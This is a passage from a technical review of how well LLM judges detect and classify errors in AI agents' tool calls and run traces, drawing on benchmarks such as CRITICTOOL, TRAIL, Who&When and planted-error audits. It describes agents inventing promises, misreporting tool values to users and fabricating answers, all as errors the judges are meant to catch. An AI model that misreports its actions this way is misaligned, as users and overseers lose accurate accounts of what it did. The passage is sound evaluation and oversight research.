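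Models may also do better when they see the purpose of each call. In a separate set of 810 cases, each step included a written thought about the goal. GPT-4o named 86.5% of the error types in this set, compared with 73.0% in the basic version of the main test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 60.7% to 71.2%, but Qwen2.5-72B stayed about the same and GPT-3.5 got worse. The two tests used different cases, so the written goals may not explain the changes.

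### Errors in the environment

CRITICTOOL also contains timeouts, refused permissions and other failures outside the model's control, which T-Eval would mostly call internal errors. Here the model doesn't have to name anything. The prompt tells it to retry a failed call no more than three times and then, depending on the version, either skip to the next part of the task or finish by asking the user what to do. The scoring program checks three things:

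1. *Retry*: does the model first repeat the identical call?
2. *Break*: does it do something else before exceeding the limit?
3. *Skip or finish*: is its new action the right next call, or a message to the user?

GPT-4o repeated the call in 21% of cases and broke off in 92%, but its new action used the right tool in only 54%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet repeated the call more often (38%) but broke off less often (56%).

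These scores don't show whether a model understood what had gone wrong. A model that correctly recognises an outage and moves straight on gets no point for retrying. If it instead blames its own arguments and changes them, it gets the point for breaking off, because its new call differs from the old one, but loses the points for the next step. A retry also earns a point after every kind of failure, even when the tool replies "Permission denied", as in the paper's example, and repeating the call seems unlikely to help.

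Zheng and colleagues come closer to testing the label. In their cases with faults in the execution environment, a model succeeds only if it also correctly reports the status, the type of failure and whether a retry makes sense. But any mistake fails the whole case, so the success rate alone doesn't show how often the models got the type of failure right.

### Paired discrimination

The experiments so far tested models on one call or its immediate consequences. Mohammadi tested judges on complete runs of a simulated support desk that handles refunds. The agent is a fixed script that verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the refund policy, checks eligibility, then either refunds the authorised amount or passes the case to a person, and replies to the customer. To make each faulty run, Mohammadi made one change to a correct run and reran the altered calls so that the tool responses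 matched them. The test set has 100 clean runs and 300 faulty ones, 50 for each of six types of error.

The table shows how often two judges flagged each kind of run. Both used the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. One judge read only the customer's request and the final reply. The other read every step and had instructions to check each one.

| Planted error | Change to the run | Reply changes? | Flagged from the reply | Flagged from all steps |
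|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | Looks up the order again instead of the policy | No | 34% | 100% |
| Invented argument | Requests the policy for a made-up product code | No | 34% | 100% |
| Skipped check | Refunds without confirming eligibility | No | 74% | 100% |
| Ignored response | Refunds more than the authorised amount | No | 76% | 100% |
| Early stop | Sends a holding message and does nothing more | Yes | 100% | 96% |
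| Invented promise | Adds a false sentence to the reply | Yes | 50% | 18% |
| None (clean run) | | | 33% | 0% |

The judge that read only the reply flagged 76% of the runs with a wrong refund, but it can't have detected this, because the script's reply was identical with and without the error. It flagged these runs because of the reply itself, and it also flagged the same reply when there was no error.

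*Paired discrimination* removes this illusion by comparing each faulty run with the clean run it came from. Let $n$ be the number of pairs, $b_{10}$ the number in which the judge flags only the faulty run, and $b_{01}$ the number in which it flags only the clean one. Then

$$\Delta = \frac{b_{10}-b_{01}}{n}$$

The score is the flag rate on the faulty runs minus the flag rate on their clean originals. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose flags don't depend on the error scores 0. On the four errors that left the reply unchanged, the judge that read only the reply scored exactly 0, and the judge that checked every step scored 1.

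The measure resembles Youden's $J$, the recall minus the false alarm rate, but $J$ pools all the clean runs, so it can still mislead. Over those four types, the judge that read only the reply flagged 54.5% of the faulty runs and 33% of all clean runs. The difference of 21.5 points comes from the kinds of request involved, though it could be mistaken for some ability to detect errors. The judge flagged 13 of 17 clean runs with a full refund and none of the 50 in which the agent correctly passed on a request that was too late, non-refundable or from the wrong customer. Skipped checks and wrong refunds can occur only in runs with a refund, which the judge often flagged even when they were clean.

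Recall on errors that a judge can't see is also unstable. Mohammadi repeated the test two months later with the same model and a newer version of the software that runs it. The judge's recall on the four types fell from 34–76% to 20–26%, while $\Delta$ stayed at 0.

The results for a smaller judge show why recall should never be reported alone. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which also read every step, flagged 99% of the faulty runs but also all 100 clean runs, so its $\Delta$ was about zero. Its F1 score was still 0.85 because three quarters of the runs in the test were faulty.

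8B models may still be able to judge tool use. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) used the same paired design for agents that work with medical records. Six judges rated 416 runs with a planted error, such as a tenfold overdose or a skipped laboratory test, and the correct runs they came from. The smallest judge, Qwen3 8B, reached a $\Delta$ of 0.67, compared with 0.81 for the two best. Mohammadi notes that a test of one small model with one prompt can't separate the model's ability from the effect of the prompt.

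### What the judge is shown

Mohammadi's two main judges differed in both their instructions and what they could read. To separate these effects, he tested all four combinations, this time with 141 clean runs so that every faulty run had a matching clean run.

| The judge reads | The judge's task | $\Delta$, reply unchanged | $\Delta$, reply changed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply only | Assess the reply | 0.00 | 0.46 | 23% |
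| Reply only | Check each step | −0.01 | 0.49 | 16% |
| All steps | Assess the reply | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0% |
| All steps | Check each step | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0% |

The judge needed to see the steps to catch errors that didn't show in the reply, whatever its instructions. Once it had the steps, the instructions also mattered. When asked only to assess the reply, it still caught every skipped check and every wrong refund, but only 32 of the 50 invented arguments and 6 of the 50 wrong tools. A developer who wants labels for individual tool calls should therefore ask for them explicitly, because a judge that reads a whole run to decide whether the customer got a good answer may ignore a useless call that did no harm.

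Ghafouri varied the judges' input in smaller steps, which isolates how much the tool responses help the judges. The figures below are averages over the six judges, all instructed to examine each step.

| The judge reads | $\Delta$, answer unchanged | $\Delta$, answer changed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Plus the tool calls | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
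| Plus the tool responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Plus the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

Without the tool responses, the judges could see that the agent had ordered potassium but not whether the patient's potassium was low. They flagged 39% of correct runs, and adding the responses cut this to 7%. With the responses, the judges also detected far more errors, especially those that changed the answer.

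Showing the judges the agent's reasoning did not help overall, and it lowered $\Delta$ by 0.18 for errors in which the agent reported a value that contradicted the record. The judges may have found the agent's explanation persuasive, but the experiment didn't test why $\Delta$ fell. T-Eval's REVIEW prompt includes the call and the response but omits the agent's reasoning, which is sensible given this evidence.

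### Errors in what the agent tells the user

The judge that checked every step caught only 9 of the 50 invented promises, although its instructions allowed the reply to assert only what the tool responses support. Of the four false sentences used, it flagged the one about a €10 voucher in all eight runs and the other three only once in 42 runs combined, so even the 18% detection rate mostly reflects the wording of one sentence.

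The judge often read the false sentence but did not flag it as an error. In one run, the agent claimed to have cancelled a subscription that was not in the records. The judge checked all six steps, found that each followed the procedure, and rated the run correct with a confidence of 0.92. A keyword search of the 41 missed cases found that 39 of the judge's explanations discussed the reply and 11 mentioned the invented content.

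Ghafouri's judges had the same weakness. Contradicted values were the hardest errors for them, with a $\Delta$ of 0.45 when they could read the full run. In nine of 40 explanations for wrong "safe" verdicts, the judge noted that the reported value contradicted the record but did not treat this as a reason to flag the run.

These mistakes occur after the tool has responded, so a label for the response wouldn't cover them. A tool's response can contain the right potassium level and be labeled "success" even though the reply gives the user the wrong number. Catching this would probably require a separate check of the reply against the tool responses, which Mohammadi did not test.

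### Naming the type, and voting

Mohammadi's judges also had to choose one of the six error types for every run they flagged. The table gives their macro-F1 on this task over all faulty runs, so an undetected error counts as a miss. For comparison, it includes a program with eight fixed rules.

| Judge | Recall | False alarms | $\Delta$ | Type macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, reply only | 61% | 33% | 0.16 | 0.30 |
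| 14B, every step | 86% | 0% | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| 14B, every step, majority of three | 84% | 1% | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| 8B, every step | 99% | 100% | −0.01 | 0.31 |
| Fixed rules | 67% | 0% | 0.60 | 0.67 |

The 14B judge that read every step detected 257 of the 300 errors but gave the wrong type for 74 of them, or 29%. About half of these mistakes involved one pair of labels. The judge found all 50 invented arguments but called 35 of them "wrong tool". The mistake is understandable, because requesting the policy for a nonexistent product is also a call that doesn't serve its purpose. Both types are input errors in T-Eval, so the coarser label would have been right in all 35 cases.

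Early stops were harder to label. The judge labelled only 14 of them correctly and called 17 "unsupported claim" and 11 "skipped precondition". An agent that stops early and says it is looking into the matter has arguably also made an unsupported claim and skipped a precondition.

Ghafouri's judges classified errors into eight types with a macro-F1 of 0.76. This is higher than Mohammadi's score, but the two aren't comparable because Ghafouri's covers only errors that the judges had already detected. Both studies, like CRITICTOOL, found that detecting an error is considerably easier than classifying it.

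Taking a majority vote didn't help. Mohammadi sampled three verdicts from the 14B judge for each run, which raised the judging time from about 10 to 30 seconds and left every measure about the same or slightly worse. Voting can correct only mistakes that vary from one sample to the next. Of the 42 invented promises that the vote missed, 32 weren't flagged in any of the three samples. Flagging a run when at least one sample flagged it would have raised recall on promises from 16% to 36%, with two false alarms in 100 clean runs.

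Combining votes from different models helped only slightly in Ghafouri's study. Using all six judges raised $\Delta$ from 0.81 for the best single judge to about 0.85, because the judges tended to miss the same errors. Combining judges with ordinary rules worked better. A majority of the judges caught 87% of the planted errors and a rule-based checker caught 71%, but 97% were caught by at least one of the two. For example, the judges caught every wrong medical code, all of which the checker missed. The checker raised no false alarms on the clean runs, but only because Ghafouri had used it to select those runs.

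### What planted errors can and cannot show

Planted errors are good evidence of what a judge can detect. The researcher knows what changed and, if each run is paired with a matching run without the error, can tell whether the change caused the judge to flag it. Planted errors also reveal which errors no judge could detect from its input, such as the four types that left the reply unchanged.

Experiments that plant a known error can't show how often a judge will be right in use, because the researcher decides how common each error is. Mohammadi's 86% recall is an average over six equally common types. If half of all errors were invented promises and the other five types shared the rest equally, the same judge would catch about 59%. When a language model replaced the scripted agent, all 13 failures that the rules found were early stops. The judge that checked each step flagged 6 of them, compared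 with 44 of the 50 planted ones.

Clean runs can be unrealistic too. Mohammadi's are scripted, so they contain no hesitation or repetition. A rule requiring the script's exact order of calls caught all 50 wrong tools without a false alarm, but it also flagged 27 of 47 model-driven runs that had passed the other checks. False alarm rates from scripted runs may therefore be too low.

Planting an error can also leave a clue. In 75 of Mohammadi's runs, the agent refunded the full price, but the unchanged reply gave the lower, authorised amount. A judge could catch this mismatch without noticing the error itself. The judge also caught the error in all 25 of the runs Mohammadi examined that had a skipped check and no such mismatch. To test whether a judge reacts to any edit at all, Ghafouri made 60 harmless changes, such as reordering the fields of a request. These made little difference to the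 verdicts.

None of these experiments tests the choice between T-Eval's labels, which is their main limitation here. Sun and colleagues planted faults in the tool but asked only for a yes or no. Huang and colleagues asked for error types only when the model itself had made the mistake. In the support-desk experiment, the tools always work. These experiments therefore don't directly measure how often a judge mislabels an outage as an input error, or a bad argument as an internal error.

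A developer could build such a test from recorded calls. One successful call to a weather tool can produce a case for each label. Changing the location to "my office" and rerunning the call produces an input error. Replacing the original response with a connection failure produces an internal error, and replacing it with a list of hotels produces an irrelevant response. The original call is labeled success and serves as the unaltered comparison for the other three. Each case needs the same four fields as in REVIEW, and the wording of the responses needs to vary across cases so that the judge can't just learn one error message.

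The gold label must also follow from what the judge can read. As in the earlier hotel reservation example, a "not found" reply can result from either an input error or an internal error. If two such cases have the same goal, call and response, the judge can't distinguish them, so its average accuracy on an equal mix of the two can't exceed 50%. The test should either accept both labels for such cases or add the evidence that distinguishes them.

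## Judges tested on annotated traces of agent runs

A judge that reads the trace of a whole run must find the steps that went wrong and label them, whereas a judge of one tool response only chooses from a handful of labels. With 32 steps and 21 types of error, there are 672 combinations of step and type, and the judge isn't told how many of them apply. Researchers call the task *failure attribution* when the aim is to name the step, agent or component that made a run fail.

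Traces of real runs contain mistakes that nobody planted, so they are closer to what a judge would label in a working system. The drawback is that the gold labels are human opinions about what went wrong.

### The TRAIL benchmark

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) contains 148 annotated traces. They come from an agent system that answered research questions from the GAIA benchmark and a coding agent that fixed bugs from SWE-bench, another benchmark. The researchers gave the coding agent extra rules, such as limits on output length, to provoke more mistakes. Four annotators with debugging experience examined the 1,987 logged steps and found 841 errors in 575 of them.

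The error categories cover reasoning, planning and system execution. The table lists the main categories that involve tools. Its last column gives the nearest T-Eval label, which is a matter of interpretation.

| TRAIL category | What it covers | Nearest T-Eval label |
|---|---|---|
| Tool selection error | The agent chooses an unsuitable tool | Input error |
| Formatting error | Badly formed code or JSON | Input error, if it is in a tool call |
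| Rate limiting, service, authentication and resource-not-found errors | Four separate categories for the HTTP codes 429, 500, 401 or 403, and 404 | Depends on the code, as in the earlier rule table |
| Environment setup error | A missing API key or wrong file permissions | Internal error, loosely |
| Timeout or resource exhaustion | For example, an infinite loop in the agent's code | Input or internal error |
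| Tool output misinterpretation | The agent misreads a response | Usually success |
| Tool-related hallucination | The agent invents a tool's output or abilities | None |

TRAIL therefore has labels for tool faults, which the automated labels of MCP-Atlas and *COCOABENCH* don't cover, but these faults are rare in its traces. Formatting errors and ignored instructions make up 353 of the 841 errors. Many other categories have very few examples each, so a judge's score on one of them depends on only a few cases.

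Reviewers later checked 63 of the traces and changed the annotations of about 5% of the steps (about 62 of 1,141). Deshpande and colleagues take this as a sign of high agreement. However, a reviewer who corrects existing annotations will probably disagree with them less often than one who annotates from scratch, and most steps contain no error to disagree about. If 29% of the steps had errors, as in the whole benchmark, the reviewers made almost one change for every five steps with an error.

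### Scores for type and location

TRAIL uses three metrics. *Category F1* measures how well the judge identifies the types of error in a trace, regardless of where they occur. *Location accuracy* measures how well it identifies the steps where errors occur, and *joint accuracy* requires it to get both the step and the type right. Scores in the table are out of 100. The first three rows come from Deshpande and colleagues, and the rest from *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026). In every row except the last, the judge reads the whole trace in one pass.

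| Judge | GAIA: type | GAIA: location | GAIA: joint | SWE-bench: type | SWE-bench: location | SWE-bench: joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21.8 | 10.7 | 2.8 | 16.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| o3 | 29.6 | 53.5 | 9.2 | Too long | Too long | Too long |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.9 | 54.6 | 18.3 | 14.8 | 23.8 | 5.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.8 | 25.9 | 8.7 | 33.0 | 7.2 | 0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.2 | 33.6 | 10.6 | 41.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
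| GPT-5.4 | 43.4 | 29.2 | 14.6 | 50.4 | 7.0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.4, one step at a time | 54.7 | 82.3 | 61.6 | 69.8 | 86.0 | 63.8 |

All three scores fell for the models of 2025 as traces got longer, with a correlation of −0.38 between trace length and location accuracy. The average GAIA trace has about 287,000 tokens (word pieces), the average SWE-bench trace has 617,000, and the longest exceed even a million-token limit. When Deshpande and colleagues raised o3's reasoning effort from low to high, its location accuracy on GAIA rose from 33 to 54.

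In most tool-related categories with published scores, the judges' results varied widely. On tool selection errors, o3 had an F1 of 53, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 27 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 26, while most of the other models scored between 0 and 8. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 67 on misread tool outputs and 57 on environment setup errors. GPT-4.1 scored below 10 on both tool selection errors and tool-related hallucinations, though it did better than o3 on formatting errors. A judge with a good average score could therefore still be unable to notice a wrong tool, the same weakness that CRITICTOOL found with planted errors.

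Newer models improved at naming error types but not at finding the steps where errors occurred. GPT-5.4's category F1 on the coding traces was more than twice that of any 2025 model, but when run in a single pass it located errors less accurately than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its scores exclude the 6% of GAIA traces and 23% of SWE-bench traces that were too long for it, so the full set would probably have been harder.

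Madvil and colleagues got far better results from the same model by giving it one step at a time. For each tool call, the model labeled the output as a valid response or an error, and rated from 1 to 5 how fully the call had fulfilled its purpose. This is close to T-Eval's REVIEW test. They then used a language model to assign the failed checks to TRAIL's categories.

The size of the improvement is hard to interpret because two papers define location accuracy differently. Madvil and colleagues use the share of the judge's reported steps that the annotators also marked, while *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) uses the share of the annotators' steps that the judge found. A judge that reports two of a trace's ten faulty steps and nothing else scores 100% by the first definition and 20% by the second. Joint accuracy has the same ambiguity. On GAIA,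 the step-by-step method's joint accuracy is higher than its category F1, which would be expected if its reports are fairly reliable but it misses many errors.

The one-pass scores also look suspiciously low. About 39% of steps on GAIA and 19% on SWE-bench contain errors, so by the first definition, a judge that flagged steps at random would be right that often. GPT-5.4 scored below both rates. One possible reason is that a judge reading a whole trace has to copy the 16-character code that identifies each step, and it may copy the wrong one. A judge given one step at a time doesn't have to copy the code, so part of the improvement may come from avoiding these errors.

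Judging steps separately can miss errors that show only across several steps. In one GAIA trace, an agent looked for figures in a YouTube video, kept repeating failed calls, and finally made up an answer. The checks on single steps caught a tool call with incorrect arguments and the invented figures, but missed the poor search strategy and the wasteful repetition. A separate check of the whole run caught those two problems but missed the incorrect arguments. A developer who labels every tool response would similarly need a second check for repeated calls.

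A fixed guess can be more accurate than a judge given little information. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), GPT-4o read the name, status and attributes of each step in 143 TRAIL traces. It never chose the gold step, and came within two steps of it in 18% of traces. Always choosing the middle step matched the gold step in 10% of GAIA traces and 3% of coding traces.

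### Making the judge search

A judge can also cope with a long trace by reading it piece by piece. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* describes Continual Search, in which the judge uses tools to open parts of the log. After its first diagnosis, the judge receives three more prompts to challenge its answer and look for evidence it hasn't read. In a control condition, the prompts contain only a request to reconsider.

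| Judge and benchmark | First answer | After reconsidering | After searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, TRAIL category F1 | 48.2 | 48.8 | 54.3 |
| GPT-5.5, TRAIL category F1 | 42.9 | 45.9 | 49.4 |
| Opus 4.8, TRAIL joint accuracy | 13.3 | 13.5 | 15.2 |
| GPT-5.5, TRAIL joint accuracy | 14.3 | 17.0 | 20.7 |
| Opus 4.8, MegaRCA-Mix F1 | 47.1 | 47.9 | 60.8 |
| GPT-5.5, MegaRCA-Mix F1 | 35.6 | 56.9 | 56.9 |

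MegaRCA-Mix is the researchers' own set of 50 failed runs, with a median log length of 286,000 tokens. In the last row, GPT-5.5 gained as much from reconsidering as from searching, so searching isn't always what helps. On TRAIL, searching gave the best result for both models, but the highest joint accuracy was still only about one in five.

Searching raised the cost per TRAIL trace for Opus 4.8 from $1.59 to $3.43. Taking a majority vote over four independent diagnoses cost $6.52 and lowered the category F1 from 48.2 to 43.0. A vote can discard a real error that only one or two diagnoses found, which may explain the drop.

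On short traces, the extra prompts made the judge worse. GPT-5.5's score fell from 51.6% to 43.7% on Who&When, a benchmark of multi-agent failures whose median trace here has only 2,400 tokens. The judge had already read nearly everything, so the prompts mainly pushed it to change its answer. A single tool response is usually even shorter, so repeatedly asking a judge whether it is sure would probably make its label worse.

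The method made the most difference for failures the agent didn't cause. MegaRCA-Mix includes runs that failed because of the benchmark, for example when a service failed or the grader didn't match the instructions. In its first answers, Opus 4.8 identified only 5% of these. After one prompt to search further, it identified 50%, and it never wrongly attributed a failure to the benchmark. The sample is small, but it suggests that a judge may attribute failures to the agent by default and need prompting to look for other causes.

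Sauron, a system by Sanayei and colleagues, adds a check on the judge's claims. The judge searches the trace and must cite the part of the log that supports each claim. Ordinary code or a second model then compares the claim with that part. If the judge writes that an account lookup returned $200 but the log has $250, the system rejects the claim. In a test on 637 pairs of runs, where one run in each pair had a planted fault, Sauron flagged 97% of the faulty runs and 2% of the clean ones. It also beat TRAIL's own judge on all three TRAIL measures.

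### Judges that blame a later step

As with Zheng and colleagues' planted faults, the step that looks worst in a trace is often a symptom of an earlier mistake. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, call this *downstream contamination*. An agent may send a plausible but wrong argument, then retry several times and get an error message each time. A judge that scores each step separately may pick the last retry as the cause of the failure because it looks worse than the original call. In one Who&When trace, a wrong click at step 12 opened an irrelevant page, and the agent spent the later steps trying to recover.

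One method uses a model's internal activations to score each step of a run, instead of asking the model for a verdict. Steps that don't fit the usual pattern get high scores, and part of each score is passed back to the earlier steps that the model attended to most. With a 9-billion-parameter model, this found the decisive step in 48% of automatically generated Who&When runs and 34% of hand-crafted ones. The best prompted judge using GPT-4o found it in 39% and 22%. The hand-crafted test set has only 29 runs, and the researchers used some labelled traces to choose the method's settings. The method outputs only a step number, so a developer would still need a judge to name the type of error.

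An error message can be harmless too. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) introduces TELBench, which contains 1,000 traces of agents doing online research. Its makers chose traces that also contain normal failed searches, tentative guesses and noise from tools, so a judge that flags everything unusual will do badly. GPT-5.5 found the earliest harmful step in six of 33 of these traces, and in eight after Continual Search. T-Eval's "unable to accomplish" would be a fair label for many of the failed searches, but wouldn't mean the agent had made a mistake.

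### Comparing a failed run with a successful one

Judges do much better when they can compare the failed run with one that worked. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (Dong, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies "skills", packages of written instructions that an agent can load for a task. The researchers collected 125 cases in which the agent failed a task with one skill but succeeded at the same task with another skill or none. They assigned each case to one of seven subcategories by hand.

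The tool SkillTriage gives GPT-5.5 both runs, the test results, the skill's text and a list of differences, such as files that the two runs saved in different places. It takes a majority vote over three answers. It chose the right broad category in 117 cases and the right subcategory in 111. Always choosing the most common answer would have got 86 categories and 46 subcategories right.

In most of the 14 wrong subcategories, the tool confused two similar labels. One confusion was between an element the agent implemented incorrectly and one it left out. If a task needs a helper function but doesn't name it, the tool may attribute the failure to nearby code instead of the missing function. Another was between a mismatched environment and a file in the wrong place. Six of the 14 answers still had the right broad category, so those mistakes would matter only to someone who needed the subcategory.

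SkillTriage did worse on 182 runs that succeeded but took much more time or computing than a comparison run. It got the category right for 145 of them and the subcategory right for 132. A slow run often had several plausible causes, such as when an agent fixed a missing software package during repeated testing.

These scores are probably higher than a judge would get on ordinary failures. The researchers had already confirmed that a skill caused each failure, removed cases with too little evidence, and written the category definitions from the same cases. A working agent rarely has a successful run of the same task to compare with, although a test call like those described earlier can sometimes supply similar evidence.

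### How often experts agree on the cause

All of these scores depend on the annotators having chosen the right step. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having three experts independently annotate the same 289 failed runs. The experts marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure and wrote down what the agent should have done. Of all the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%.

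These shares imply that when one expert marked a step, another expert also marked it about 48% of the time on average. A judge as good as these experts would therefore look wrong about half the time if a benchmark used one expert's marks as its gold labels.

Some of the disagreement comes from different ideas of the right strategy. One analyst may expect the agent to search the web first, while another accepts an agent that starts by writing code. Other disagreements may be oversights, since the longer traces averaged 33 steps and took each expert about half an hour. The experts didn't meet afterwards to discuss their differences, so the 56.1% probably includes some mistakes as well as defensible judgments.

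The benchmark, MP-Bench, keeps all the experts' marks and ranks the steps by how many experts chose them. To test a model, In and colleagues ran it three times, ranked the steps by how many runs chose them, and scored how closely this ranking matched the experts' on a scale from 0 to 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on hand-crafted agent systems and 0.79 on automatically designed ones, while random rankings scored 0.13 and 0.31. Combining one answer from each of three different models usually worked better than combining three from the same model. More runs also generally helped, perhaps because a ranking keeps the minority answers that a majority vote discards.

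In and colleagues conclude that models are capable of failure attribution and that they scored poorly on earlier benchmarks because those accepted only one answer. The first claim seems too strong. The score of 0.44 is for a ranking, which gives partial credit, so it can't be compared with the share of exact steps found on another benchmark, and it is still well below 1. But the experts' disagreement does show that a low exact score is partly due to the benchmark.

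Experts might agree more about a single tool response than about a whole run, because they have fewer strategies to consider. But two labels can be defensible for the same response, as in T-Eval's film lookup.

### A word counter that finds planted errors

Planting the errors avoids disputes about the gold label, but it can let a program score well without checking one step against another. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, tested whether this was possible on three benchmarks.

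The first, Who&When Pro, creates errors by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step and then letting the run continue. Two of its eight text-based agent systems, smolagents and ALFAgent, record the agent's reasoning. ALFAgent plays a text game about household tasks. In one run, it has searched several drawers for a book and found nothing. At the step with the added instruction, it writes that "the book has been accounted for" and goes to put it on the sofa. A careful judge would catch this error by checking the previous step, where the drawer was empty.

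Xu and Gao trained a simple classifier that counts words and word pairs, giving more weight to rare ones. It scored each step without access to the task or the other steps, so its scores couldn't reflect whether the agent had found the book. They tested it on tasks that weren't in its training data.

| Method | ALFAgent (311 runs) | smolagents (3,276 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Word-count classifier, reasoning only | 100% | 95.2% |
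| Word-count classifier, everything except reasoning | 21.2% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.2% | Not tested |
| o3 | 56.3% | Not tested |

The classifier's most useful words included "already", "keeps", "so" and "now", which are common when an agent says it has made progress. In some runs, the planted reasoning began with "Repetitive loop". Deleting the recurring phrases lowered the classifier's accuracy only to 98.4%. Oddly, the language models did worst on steps where the reasoning explicitly mentioned a loop. GPT-4.1 found 8 of those 53 errors, but 175 of the 257 other errors that had reasoning at the faulty step.

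The classifier could succeed even if the planted text is realistic because, as Xu and Gao point out, some steps may state the mistake plainly enough for a careful reader to recognise it without the rest of the run. Whether or not the text is realistic, a high score on these runs isn't evidence that a judge compared the steps.

When GPT-4.1 was wrong, it usually chose a step after the planted error, which fits the idea of downstream contamination. This was true of 87 of its 128 wrong answers, and of 105 of Claude Sonnet 5's 133. These late answers were typically eight steps after the error.

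### Fine-tuned judges that learn the artefact

ALFAgent contains a second clue to the planted error's location. When a run continues after the error, the later steps contain no reasoning text. A program that chooses the last step with any reasoning text finds the error in 310 of 311 runs, without interpreting the text.

To find out whether judges used this clue, Xu and Gao wrote task-related reasoning into the empty fields after the error. They left the error in place, so a judge that had found it without the clue should have given the same answer. They tested ordinary models and two small Qwen models that they had fine-tuned (trained further) on the benchmark's labels. The table gives the accuracy before and after the change. Each fine-tuned model has two results because Xu and Gao trained it twice.

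| Judge | Original runs | Reasoning added after the error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | 54.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, not fine-tuned | 51.4% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 99.7% and 99.7% | 64.0% and 68.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned | 100% and 99.7% | 2.3% and 0.6% |

A 1.5-billion-parameter judge appeared to be 41 points better than GPT-4.1 before the change, but was almost always wrong afterwards. The fine-tuned judges had learned to rely on where the reasoning stopped, although they rarely simply chose the last step with reasoning. Their new wrong answers were all steps after the error, mostly towards the end of the run.

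The wording of the added text doesn't explain the collapse by itself, since the text lowered the word-count classifier's score by only 9 points and the untrained Qwen3-8B's by 4.5. Inserting a generic sentence before the error also didn't lower the fine-tuned judges' scores. These tests cover one agent system and one way of planting errors, so fine-tuning may work better on more varied data. But a developer who trains a cheap judge on planted errors should test it on traces from another source before relying on it.

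### Natural and planted errors in one test

The test in the second benchmark, AFTraj, has 163 failures, of which 108 are planted and 55 are mistakes that agents made on their own. The method being tested reads each run one turn at a time and must raise an alarm at the turn where the failure begins.

| Method | Natural | Planted | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on Qwen3-8B's internal activations | 30.9% | 77.8% | 62.0% |
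| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.5% | 63.9% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.5% | 48.1% | 50.3% |
| Word-count classifier, current turn only | 20.0% | 65.7% | 50.3% |

GPT-4.1 and the word-count classifier each found 82 failures, but only 36 were found by both. They tied because of the benchmark's mix of errors, and GPT-4.1 would do much better than the classifier if a larger share of the failures were natural rather than planted. The order of the top two methods also depends on the mix. The classifier on internal activations leads only when planted errors make up more than about 63% of the test, and in this benchmark they make up 66%.

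Planting alone may not explain the difference between natural and planted errors. All the coding failures in the test are planted, while most failures from runs with tools and environments are natural. Among the 68 tool and environment failures, the word-count classifier's advantage on planted errors shrank from 46 points to 12.5, and the remaining advantage could be due to chance. The classifier's training data also contained about twice as many planted failures as natural ones. However, in a larger sample of 468 tool and environment failures, a classifier that used the words was better at finding planted errors, but not natural ones, than one that used only the turn's position, length and format. This supports the view that planting leaves recognisable wording.

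GPT-4.1 scored six points higher on natural errors than on planted ones, though the difference could be chance. So testing on planted errors doesn't always make an untrained judge look better than it is. It is mainly misleading for methods trained on such errors.

### When the metric rewards blaming everyone

The third benchmark, Aegis, tests whether a judge can identify which agents in a conversation made mistakes. Its micro-F1 score pools the named agents from all 600 conversations and gives partial credit for an incomplete answer. GPT-4.1 scored 50.0, and a program that blamed every agent scored 49.2. When Xu and Gao counted only answers that named exactly the right agents, GPT-4.1 scored 20.7% and the program scored 1.5%.

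GPT-4.1 scored low partly because many gold labels differed from the agents' listed names only in capitalization or spacing, and the scoring program treated these as mismatches. Ignoring such differences raised GPT-4.1's micro-F1 from 50.0 to 67.3.

### How much to trust a benchmark score

These audits cast more doubt on high scores than on low ones. The ordinary judges showed little sign of using the missing-reasoning clue, so their scores of 56–59% on ALFAgent probably reflect real but limited ability. A score near 100% on the same runs could come from a good judge, but also from a simple program that counts words or checks for empty fields. A high score could also come from guessing where errors are usually planted. In two sets of video-agent runs, always choosing the last step was right in 63.3% of runs on average, compared with 59.8% for GPT-4.1.

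Comparing each faulty run with its clean original, as Mohammadi did, doesn't remove this doubt. If planting an error leaves a telltale phrase, it appears only in the faulty run, so a judge that reacts to it would still get a perfect paired score. Harmless edits, like those Ghafouri used, partly guard against this, but only if they leave the same kind of telltale phrases as the planted errors. One way to arrange this would be to have the same language model write both.

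Xu and Gao recommend reporting a judge's accuracy on only the cases that a simple predictor gets wrong. On AFTraj, GPT-4.1 found 46 (57%) of the 81 failures that the word counter missed. That is better evidence that it checked the traces than its overall 50.3%. The measure can't be used on ALFAgent because the word counter missed no failures there.

A developer building a test for T-Eval's labels could run the same check by training a word-count classifier on the tool responses without their goals or arguments. The classifier should identify many internal errors, since a message like "connection refused" is a legitimate sign of one. If it can also identify input errors among responses that look normal, the planted cases probably contain a clue that real ones wouldn't have.

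## Tests for bias in the judge

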